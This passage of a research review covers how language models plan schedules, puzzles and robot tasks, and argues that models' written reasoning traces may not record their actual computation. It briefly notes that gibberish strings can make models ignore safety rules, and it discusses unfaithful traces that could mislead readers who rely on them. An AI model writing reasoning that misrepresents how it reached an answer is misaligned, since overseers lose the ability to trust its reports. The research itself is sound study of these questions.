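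The control also partly measures the effect it is supposed to rule out, because if the order of the constraints affects a model, two different shuffles should produce different schedules too. The test could miss even a high sensitivity to order if every shuffle disturbs the model equally. For themes and rephrasing, Sharma and Sharma warn that a result within the noise doesn't mean there was no effect, and the same is true of shuffling.

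A cleaner control would repeat exactly the same prompt several times. The researchers ran each prompt once at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token, and treated the output as deterministic. In practice it may not be, since Valmeekam and colleagues note that OpenAI's models never gave fully repeatable answers at that setting.

GPT-5.5's median change of zero is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a median stays at zero as long as more than half of the problems are unaffected. Even a loss of 22.5% of the problems, which is what GPT-5.5 lost under full variation, would not move it. For shuffling, the upper quartile was also zero, but up to a quarter of the problems could still have changed. For rephrasing, the upper quartile was slightly above zero, so rephrasing may have affected GPT-5.5 more than shuffling did. Feasibility rates for each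 change on its own would show how stable GPT-5.5 was, but the paper gives them only for the plain and fully varied versions.

### Which models reasoned first?

The instructions required models to output only the schedule, with no explanation or code. A reasoning model can follow them and still work on the problem in a hidden trace. Any other model has to write the first start time before it has worked out any of the rest of the schedule.

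We therefore need to know which of the thirteen models reasoned. The paper's appendix gives each model's exact version and the full instructions, and states that all the models ran under "default settings", but it doesn't give any model's reasoning setting. It does report a total of about 920 million output tokens, or roughly 17,000 per answer across all the paper's tests. That is far more than most of these schedules need, so at least some models probably reasoned at length, but the paper doesn't break down the total by model.

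The scores also suggest this. Claude Opus 4.6 produced no feasible schedule for any of the 262 job-shop problems, but Tso and colleagues found that it solved 80% of theirs with reasoning turned on. Their problems may have been smaller, though some of the 262 are small too. GPT-5.4 also scored zero on the job-shop problems, while GPT-5.5, released weeks later, scored 98%. A difference in default settings would explain such a gap more easily than a sudden improvement in scheduling ability. If the settings did differ, the ranking partly reflects which providers turn reasoning on by default.

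This matters more for the low scores than for the finding about wording. GPT-5.5 probably did reason, yet under full variation it still failed more than a quarter of the problems it had solved. It is not known whether it would solve them with a larger reasoning budget, because Sharma and Sharma left extended reasoning to future work.

### Writing a program instead

In a smaller experiment, Sharma and Sharma let nine of the models write a program to solve each of the 470 varied problems. GPT-5.4's score rose from 8.5% to 39.6%, and it went from solving none of the 100 job-shop problems to solving all of them. It evidently interpreted those problems correctly and failed only when it had to write the schedule directly.

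Code did not help everywhere. GPT-5.4 still solved none of the one-week nurse rosters or timetables, and Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 34.7% to 14.6% overall. A program has to state every constraint correctly to be useful, much as GPT-5-mini had to describe the Sokoban corridor correctly before a planner could solve it.

Agents that can run their programs and correct them do better, at least on some problems. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents on planning space missions. One task was to share out antenna time on NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft. The agents scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on a measure of how much requested time went unmet, where 0 is best. Simple scheduling rules scored about 0.88, and a specialised optimization program scored 0.30. The agents had two hours for each problem, while the optimization program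 took about 20 hours.

A later version of the study, retitled *AstroAgentBench*, tested newer agents, including ones built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on seven kinds of task. The best agents now matched or beat the reference programs on several of these tasks. But the reference programs don't guarantee the best possible schedule, and the tasks changed along with the agents, so comparing the two versions doesn't directly measure progress.

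The most successful agents wrote a new solver for each problem and used the official verifier's error messages to correct it. They also kept their best valid schedule while they tried to improve on it. In one run, an agent relied on its own checking program, which found no faults in a schedule for taking stereo images, but the official verifier rejected the schedule and the run scored zero. Of the 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid answer, and another 9.1% with a valid answer that scored zero.

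### Right on every repeat and every variant

Average scores don't show whether a model is reliable on a particular problem. A stricter measure is consistency, which means being right on every repeat and every variant of a question. None of the scheduling studies reports consistency, but GPT-5.5 can't have solved more than 61.5% of the 470 matched problems in every version, because it solved only 61.5% of them in the fully varied version.

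*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule for rearranging letters. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Multiplying these chances over the four questions in a family gives the family's consistency score, which is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all right. A single mistake can lower this score sharply. If a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six, it has 23 of 24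 answers right, or 96%, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33%.

Here are the results for the five best models, with consistency scores for two groups of questions as well:

| Model | One try | Consistency | Consistency, maths and algorithms | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
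| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% for consistency. If mistakes were independent, a model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The five models do much better because their mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only on some tries.

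The variants are also less equivalent than the versions of a scheduling problem. Shuffling a scheduling problem doesn't change its solutions, but a variant here may show a different picture and have a different answer. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models rarely failed the other three. That variant was probably harder, so the failures on it are poor evidence that models respond erratically to small changes.

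The way Kelly and colleagues selected questions makes the models look less reliable than they would be in ordinary use. They kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once, and they applied the same rule to the variants. They also didn't measure how consistent people are. Four people answered each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. At that rate, a person would get all four of a set of four such questions right about 68% of the time, so the results don't show that the best models are less consistent than people.

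More reasoning made some models much more consistent on written tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on maths and algorithms rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while Gemini 4 Neon was about as consistent overall at low effort as at its highest setting. None of these questions is a scheduling problem, but Carbon's improvement is a good reason to repeat the scheduling tests at higher effort before concluding that sensitivity to wording is a lasting weakness. On vision questions, the same increase in effort raised Carbon's consistency only from 66.8% to 69.9%, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

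## Planning from images: errors of seeing and errors of planning

When a multimodal model's plan fails, the model may have misread the picture, misapplied a rule, or planned badly. Suppose it is shown a Sokoban board and pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck because the player can't pull. The model may have misjudged the box's position by one square, assumed the player could pull the box back out, or not looked far enough ahead.

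A success rate doesn't distinguish errors of seeing from errors of planning. If one model misreads 60% of boards and solves all the others, and another reads every board correctly but finds a plan for only 40%, both score 40%. Training on pictures would help only the first. To tell such models apart, researchers test each ability separately and also give the same problem in text.

### The same boards as pictures and as text

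Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, did both with a benchmark they call GridProbe. Every Sokoban board comes as an image and as a grid of characters, with # for a wall, @ for the player and $ for a box. The two prompts differ only in how they describe the input. Four stage tests check the abilities that solving a board depends on:

- **Recognition:** say what a marked square contains.
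- **Localization:** give the row and column of a marked square.
- **Single-step prediction:** given a board and one move, say where the player starts and ends and which of five things happens. The player can walk, push a box, or run into a wall, a box with a wall behind it, or a box with another box behind it.
- **State tracking:** give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

The models also had to solve 225 boards with one to three boxes. They did this once by writing the whole plan in one response, and once with feedback, giving up to three moves at a time and then seeing the new board. For every task, the researchers calculated

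visual cost = accuracy from text − accuracy from images

They then gave each model one main bottleneck, using three checks in a fixed order:

1. If the model's single-step accuracy from text is not significantly above 40%, its bottleneck is rule application. Three of the five outcomes are blocked moves, so a model that never predicts one can score at most 40%.
2. Otherwise, if the model has a significant visual cost on recognition or localization, and also on solving boards with feedback, its bottleneck is visual perception.
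3. Otherwise, its bottleneck is planning.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage correct from images and the second is from text:

| Model | Locating a square | Predicting one move | Solving in one response | Solving with feedback | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 61.8 / 66.2 | 81.3 / 85.3 | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 82.2 / 80.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | Planning |
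| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 83.3 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 1.3 / 8.9 | 5.8 / 32.4 | Perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 81.2 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | Rules |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 / 24.6 | 20.7 / 22.0 | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 5.3 | Rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 / 4.2 | 19.7 / 20.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Rules |

GPT-6.1 did slightly better from text than from images, though the four-point gap with feedback could be due to chance. The number of boxes mattered much more. In one response, GPT-6.1 solved 78.7% of one-box boards from images and 45.3% of three-box boards. From text, its success fell from 77.3% to 53.3%. Since success also dropped without a picture, misreading the picture can't be the main reason for the drop.

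This applies to clearly drawn boards. When Zhang and colleagues drew mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of the marked squares. Printing row and column numbers along the border raised the figure to 88.8%.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, had a very different problem, which was locating squares in images. It located 83.3% of squares from text but only 23.3% from images. Adding numbers along the border raised its accuracy from images to 75.4%, so the model could evidently find the marked square but miscounted the rows and columns. Without the numbers, accuracy fell from 40.4% on boards six squares wide to 8.8% on boards twelve squares wide. When the model wrongly predicted the outcome of a move from an image, it had also misplaced the player in 78% of cases.

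When a model plans poorly even from text, a small drop in its score on images is little evidence that it reads images well. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved only 8.9% of Sokoban boards from text in a single response, so its score could drop by at most 8.9 points when it saw the boards as images, and it dropped by 7.6. On mazes with feedback, where every move is reversible and planning is easier, the same model's score dropped by 37.7 points from text to images.

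### Models that know the rules but fail the rule test

Zhang and colleagues repeated the single-step test on the four models labeled "rules", this time telling them what the next two squares contained instead of giving them a board. Three of the models then scored between 89% and 98%. They knew the rules but could not find the right two squares, even in a text grid, which could equally be called a failure to read the board. Only MiniCPM-V 4.6, which scored 22.7%, seemed not to know the rules.

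The results for InternVL3.5-8B show another problem with the label. With feedback, the model solved 65.8% of mazes from text but only 8.9% from images, which looks like poor vision. The checks still attribute its failures to rule application, because it predicted only 39% of single maze moves correctly from text, where guessing would give 33%. But a model that couldn't apply the rules would not solve two thirds of the mazes, since random moves solve about 7%. The single-step test must be harder in some way than choosing a useful move.

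Reasoning before answering may also matter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct have the same architecture, but only the first writes a chain of thought before answering. From text, the Thinking model predicted 81% of single moves correctly, and the Instruct model predicted 22%.

### Training only the vision module

Models that read boards well tend to solve more of them. This correlation is weak evidence that misreading causes failures, because a larger or newer model may be better at both for unrelated reasons. A more direct test is to improve one model's reading without changing anything else and see whether it solves more boards.

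Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They trained only its vision module, which turns an image into input for the language model, and left the language model, which does the reasoning, unchanged. They used 20,000 training questions about what boards contain and where, none of which involved a move, a rule or a plan.

| Test, from images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a square | 23.3% | 90.8% |
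| Predicting one move | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Tracking the player's position | 43.1% | 67.9% |
| Solving Sokoban with feedback | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Solving mazes in one response | 13.8% | 67.1% |

The improvement must have come through the images, since nothing else had changed. It also carried over to mazes, which were not in the training questions. Without any training, printing row and column numbers on the boards raised Sokoban success with feedback by almost as much, to 18.7%.

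More training was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained the same module on the same number of images, but with a solver's plans as the answers, the model solved only 11.1% of mazes. Board-reading questions also did not help Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which had a different bottleneck. It learned to locate every marked square but still predicted single moves at chance and solved almost no boards. For a third model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, the bottleneck checks predicted that better reading would not help it solve Sokoban. Its localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, but its success with feedback rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%.

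The experiment shows that misreading caused some, but not most, of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's failures. After training, it still failed four out of five Sokoban boards. About 155 of its 225 games ended with a push that made the board unsolvable, the same as before training.

The maze results also show a weakness in the formula for visual cost, which compares two imperfect ways of reading a board. After training, the model solved 67.1% of mazes from images but only 52.0% from text, with the same language model doing the reasoning, so text grids must be hard to read too. Even from text, the untrained model located only 61.7% of squares on the largest boards. Accuracy from text therefore can't be taken as what a model would achieve if it saw perfectly.

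### Planning as the leftover category

No check in GridProbe tests planning directly. A model gets the "planning" label when the other two labels don't apply, which can happen even if the model reads both images and text badly. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately, passed the rule check but located only 40.8% of squares from images and 35.8% from text. Because it did no worse with images than with text, the checks would put it in the same category as GPT-6.1.

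The evidence about GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is better. With feedback, they saw the board again after at most three moves, so they had little to keep track of. They still failed 140 games across images and text, and 131 of these ended in a push that made the board unsolvable. Both models predicted single moves almost perfectly, so the most likely explanation is that they failed to look ahead.

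This is still an inference, though. None of the stage tests checks whether a model can tell that a given push would make the board unsolvable. Such a test would help to separate a model that can't recognise a fatal push from one that doesn't check for it. The researchers also could not retrain these two closed models, so there is no planning counterpart to the vision experiment. They did train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 8,000 boards with a solver's plans, but its success rate with text input and feedback fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. Copying solutions was evidently a poor way to teach planning, but the drop doesn't show what the model was missing.

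### Building a railway and repairing it

In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing planning directly. They gave models puzzles that involve adding pieces of track to a small railway. The model submits a complete layout, then a simulator moves all the cars at once, and the model can't intervene while they are moving. The cars must reach the engine in the right order without derailing or colliding, and some must stop at a station on the way.

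The researchers studied GPT-6.1 Terra most closely, on 180 puzzles:

| Task | From images | From text |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the board exactly | 97.2% | not tested |
| Predict four future states of a working layout | 70.2% | 91.3% |
| Build a working layout, first attempt | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Build one within five attempts, with pictures of each failure | 39.6% | 42.6% |

As with GPT-6.1 in Sokoban, giving the model the board as text made little difference to success. The model used the rules in the prompt. When the prompt left out how gates, stations and other mechanisms work, success on the first attempt fell to 16.9%.

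Following a given layout takes no choices, so anyone would find it easier than building one, which means choosing among a huge number of layouts. The gap between predicting and building is therefore less informative than how success varied with the number of squares that different cars had to share. Among puzzles that took a search program a moderate amount of work, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 76% within five attempts when cars shared at most two squares, and 4% when they shared more than twelve. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 100% to 80%. Fitting several routes together was apparently harder for both models than laying each one.

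Li and colleagues ran the detailed tests only on Terra, so the results may not apply to stronger models. On a set of 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.5% within five attempts and Terra solved 5.5%. When Sol's first layout failed, it was usually because cars got in each other's way. Terra's first-layout failures were mostly derailments and answers in the wrong format. A derailment can result from placing a curve the wrong way round, so it need not reflect a failure to coordinate routes.

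Over three runs of the 180 puzzles, Terra's first attempts produced 417 failed layouts. After seeing pictures of the failure, the model removed the fault in 175 of them. When it started again without seeing the failure, the same fault disappeared in only 70. The pictures clearly helped it find the problem, but just 43 of the 175 corrected layouts worked, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. In one example, each new attempt changed a single square, which fixed the last failure and caused another.

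Feedback also had no clear advantage over starting again with the same number of tokens. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and attempts with pictures solved 39.1%. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern on three of the four problems that Stechly and colleagues gave it in 2024. GPT-6.1 Sol went on to solve 58 of the 139 hard puzzles it had failed at first, but there is no equal-token comparison with fresh attempts for this model.

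### Older models and longer tasks

Results from earlier in 2026 suggest that vision plays a larger role in these failures. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 multi-turn tasks, including jigsaws, mazes and moving a simulated robot arm. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a success rate of 46.6% on the easy versions and 26.0% on the hard ones. The researchers also rewrote four of the tasks in text characters. GPT-5 did far better on most of these, often with three or four times its success rate on the image versions.

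GPT-6.1 showed no such gap in Sokoban. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may read boards better, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Text was not always easier in *VisGym* either. Every model did better with images on a matchstick-equation puzzle, probably because the text version drew the digits as distorted shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one task, worse on another, and showed no clear difference on the remaining two.

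Many failures involved losing track of what had already happened. Models walked into the same wall again after receiving a message that it was there. On four tasks, they generally did better when they could see the last few turns, up to about four, but worse when they could see the whole history. They also relied on written messages about the result of each move. When Wang and colleagues removed these messages and left only the pictures, average performance fell for all four models they tested this way.

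Showing a model a picture of the finished puzzle usually helped, but on two tasks it made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse, and they often stopped too early. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given pairs of starting and finished pictures and asked whether they were exactly the same, it wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs from one task and 57% from the other. Failure to see the difference therefore explains at least part of the early stopping, which had looked like poor judgement.

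These results are already old. In GridProbe, Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the player's correct final position from images, after up to 20 moves, and GPT-6.1 did so 87.9% of the time. But the boards were at most eight squares wide and had numbered rows and columns, so these scores don't show that newer models can keep track of a three-dimensional maze or a robot arm. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual mistakes were still the most common kind of mistake in November 2026.

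### Plans made without looking

Text and image scores are only comparable if the problems are the same. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 69.4% of the text tasks, 84.2% of the image tasks and 76.0% of the video tasks. The three groups contain different tasks, so GPT-5 may have scored highest on the image tasks because they were easier for it, not because it understands pictures better than words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest score was on the image tasks, at 44.6%, compared with 59.1% for text and 62.0% for video.

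Its comparison of whole plans with single steps is sounder, because it uses the same 300 tasks for both. All twelve models did better when they only had to choose the next action and could see the results of earlier ones. GPT-4o rose from 27.7% to 73.7%, and GPT-5 from 80.0% to 87.3%. A language model graded the answers in both settings.

Some of the benchmark's tasks are impossible because a picture that the plan depends on is missing. GPT-5 declined 89% of these tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro declined only 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%. If a model makes a plausible guess about what the missing picture showed, its plan may look sensible.

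Scores for robot planning can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) showed models pictures from real robots and asked for a sequence of steps for completing a household or workplace task. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9 out of 100 on these long plans with the pictures and 73.7 without them. Removing the pictures cut its score on questions about what they showed from 56.2 to 27.1, so the model did use them when the questions required them. For the long plans, the written instruction and general knowledge about such tasks seem to have been enough.

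People scored only 54.5 on the same long plans, well below GPT-5.4 with or without pictures. This is probably because the scoring favours plans that resemble the reference answer, rather than because people are that much worse at planning household tasks. The grader was another multimodal model, which compared each plan with the reference and then predicted what would happen if it were carried out. Its scores correlated well with human judgements (0.83), but unlike VAL, it can't check each action exactly.

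Luo and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the models' plans. Missing steps and wrong actions made up 45%, physically or spatially impossible steps 25%, confused objects or details 24%, and formatting errors 6%. Errors of seeing can cause missing steps as well as confused objects. A robot's plan may leave out "open the drawer" because of a planning error or because the model misidentified a closed drawer as open.

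Pictures mattered more when the instruction was indirect, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of a request for a drink. On these instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 50.8 with pictures and 38.5 without. Pictures are also essential for working out why a robot's movement failed, for example whether the gripper was in the wrong place or just at the wrong angle. The best model answered 43.7% of these questions correctly, and people answered only 47.3% correctly.

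## The case that written reasoning is not a record of the computation

A model's written reasoning can improve its answer without describing how the model found it. Kambhampati's group now accepts that reasoning models solve many problems that earlier models could not, but it rejects the usual interpretation of the text these models write before answering. In *Position* (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues urge researchers to stop calling this text "thinking". They use the neutral term "intermediate tokens" and argue that the text may help the model for reasons unrelated to what a reader takes it to mean.

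The argument starts with how the models are trained. In the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, the reward depends on the final answer, not on the content of the trace. A sound derivation and a muddled one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer, so training does not require the text to be a valid argument, let alone an accurate account of the computation. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese, and R1 writes readable English only because DeepSeek gave it extra training for that purpose.

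R1's traces also contain words such as "aha", which DeepSeek presented as marking a moment of insight. Human writing is full of such words, and a model trained on it might produce them whether or not it had any insight. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model has no internal state that could change suddenly, since each step differs from the last only by one extra token. This argument is weaker, because a model could well produce a word such as "wait" because it detected a contradiction in the text so far.

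As an alternative, they suggest that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some added text A for which

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

and A need not make sense to people. Strings of gibberish can make models ignore their safety rules, for example. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. The inequality can't decide the matter, though, because a correct derivation would satisfy it too.

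Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some traces may be meaningful, and they exclude tool calls from their argument because the receiving program must be able to interpret them. They mainly object to using a trace to decide whether to trust an answer. In a companion experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary of one trusted the model's answer more, even when the answer was wrong.

### Traces that a program can check

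No program can reliably check pages of English reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on traces in a fixed format. The models had to find a path between two cells of a 30 by 30 grid, moving up, down, left or right around walls.

The traces came from A* ("A star"), a search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored from. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken to get there (g) to an estimate of the steps remaining (h), and it always explores next from the cell with the lowest total. Here, h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Take this small maze, with S for the start, G for the goal and # for a wall:

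```
y=2   .  .  G
y=1   .  #  #
y=0   .  S  .
     x=0 x=1 x=2
```

A "create" line puts a cell on the open list, and a "close" line marks it as explored. Each line gives x, y, g and h:

```
create 1 0 c0 c3
close  1 0 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c4
create 2 0 c1 c2
close  2 0 c1 c2
close  0 0 c1 c4
create 0 1 c2 c3
close  0 1 c2 c3
create 0 2 c3 c2
close  0 2 c3 c2
create 1 2 c4 c1
close  1 2 c4 c1
create 2 2 c5 c0
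close  2 2 c5 c0
```

The cell to the right of the start has a total of 3 and the cell to the left has a total of 5, so A* tries the right one first. That cell is a dead end, so A* goes back to the left one and follows the only route to the goal, which takes five moves.

The checker replays a trace line by line and marks the whole trace invalid if it finds a single fault. A line is faulty if it enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also close the goal, and the final plan must match the path found in the trace.

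The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, with no earlier training. The main ones each learned from 500,000 mazes.

### Swapping the traces

In the central experiment, the researchers paired each maze and its correct plan with the trace from a different maze. A model trained on this data learns to write out a search of some other maze and then give the correct path through the one it was given.

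The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells. Drunkard's Walk mazes are like open caves, and the last kind has walls scattered at random.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
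| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for correct traces and 10.0% for no traces. The difference between swapped and correct traces could be due to chance, but the advantage of either over no traces could not. Among the models trained on mazes with random walls, swapped traces led to much better results than correct ones on the unfamiliar Drunkard's Walk mazes (95.4% against 62.1%). The advantage was smaller but still large when the researchers repeated the training from different random weights (87.8% against 66.3%). The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid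 trace.

These results are the best evidence for the group's position. The swapped models' traces looked like careful searches, but none of them accurately described how the model found its path.

### Validity on harder mazes

Models trained on correct traces also wrote some invalid ones before correct plans. This was rare on familiar mazes (2.3% of the Wilson model's correct plans) but became common on harder ones. To measure this, Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes and graded difficulty by the length of A*'s own trace:

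| Length of A*'s trace, in tokens | Mazes solved | Correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (easier than in training) | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The paper concludes that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. But the test is strict. Each line takes five tokens, so the longest traces have 800 to 900 lines, and a model that got 99.9% of lines right would write a fully valid trace of that length less than half the time. The paper reports only the first error in each trace, so it doesn't show whether the rest of the trace made sense.

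The paper's own figures contradict its claim of "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces. Across all 5,000 test mazes, about 96% of the main Wilson model's correct plans followed a valid trace. At most about 16% of its wrong plans followed a trace that obeyed the rules of A* all the way to the goal. The association is strong, even though part of it comes from the two kinds of maze with loops, where the model got neither the plan nor the trace right.

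Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more valid. The researchers gave the models further training that rewarded correct plans, then tested each on the kind of maze it knew:

| Model | Mazes solved, before and after | Correct plans with a valid trace, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97% → 98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
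| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The third model got much better at mazes while its traces got much worse. The fault that increased most was closing a cell that was not on the open list. The model may have started to skip bookkeeping it didn't need, which would break the rules of A* without making the trace meaningless. Even so, rewarding correct answers did not keep the traces accurate.

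### Does a longer trace mean a harder problem?

Kambhampati and colleagues think that the long traces people often take as a sign of a model working harder may instead result from training, because a method that spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over all the tokens can favour longer text. In a similar dispute over comparisons with people, de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the "cost of thinking" is similar in reasoning models and humans, and two published replies have since objected.

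In the maze study, the researchers compared the lengths of the Wilson model's traces and A*'s traces for the same mazes. Across all test mazes, the Pearson correlation was 0.008, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the lengths, was 0.41. On random-wall mazes alone, both were 0.02.

On Wilson mazes, however, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote more where A* had to search more. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few traces ran to the 32,000-token limit. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the match on mazes of a familiar type is an artefact of the training data. But the test mazes were new, and the model still had to produce traces of roughly the right relative length for each, which it could have done by carrying out the search, among other ways.

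The absence of any correlation on random walls is also less informative than it looks, because the Wilson model solved none of those mazes and so had no working method whose effort could vary. The model also solved only five of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, which should have been trivial, and it often wrote until it ran out of space. For this model, an unusually long trace was a better sign of an unfamiliar maze than of a difficult one.

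### What the swap leaves open

The experiment shows that a model can learn to solve mazes while writing traces unrelated to those mazes. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores its traces. The two models were trained differently and may have learned different methods. A model trained on swapped traces has to learn to get the path from the maze, because the trace doesn't help predict the plan. If the traces are correct, they already contain the path, and the model can learn to copy it.

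The results suggest that the second kind of model did use its traces. The model trained on random walls and correct traces solved 62.1% of the caves, while its swapped counterpart solved 95.4%. There would be no obvious reason for this gap if the model had ignored what it wrote, but if it relied on its traces, mistakes in them would hurt its performance.

In another experiment, the group swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell, but it recovered when they swapped all of them. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. But accuracy would probably also fall if models learned to rely on correct traces and were misled by the occasional wrong one.

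A more direct test is to alter a trained model's trace and see whether its plan changes. Researchers have done this with large models, and the effect can differ between parts of a trace. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that, in one game, the trace influenced the chosen move, but removing the moves that the model had written out far ahead made little difference.

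The 95.4% result also lacks a baseline, because the paper gives no score for a model trained on random-wall mazes without traces. Swapped traces may have improved performance, or they may only have hurt it less than correct traces did.

### The same swap in a larger model

Small models trained from scratch may behave differently from large ones that have already read much of the web. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a model with about 20 times as many parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences:

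| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Plans only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because swapped traces still gave a large improvement over the model before fine-tuning. But the swapped traces added nothing useful, since plans alone improved the model as much or more on every kind of maze except random walls, where both scored below 1%.

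Correct traces did help where there was room for improvement. They raised the score on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct plan on the three kinds of maze without loops came with a valid trace. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, correct traces did worse than plans alone, and only a third of the correct plans had a valid trace. The larger model's traces seem to have been useful and accurate on mazes like those in its training, but neither useful nor accurate on Drunkard's Walk mazes.

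### A replication with sums

Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap with school mathematics. The problems define quantities in terms of each other, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so the count restarts at 0 after 22. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut) and as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and each marsh has 16 × 21 = 14 organs.

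The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. In the "partly scrambled" versions, the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the first 10% or 30% of a trace's sentences and left the rest intact:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
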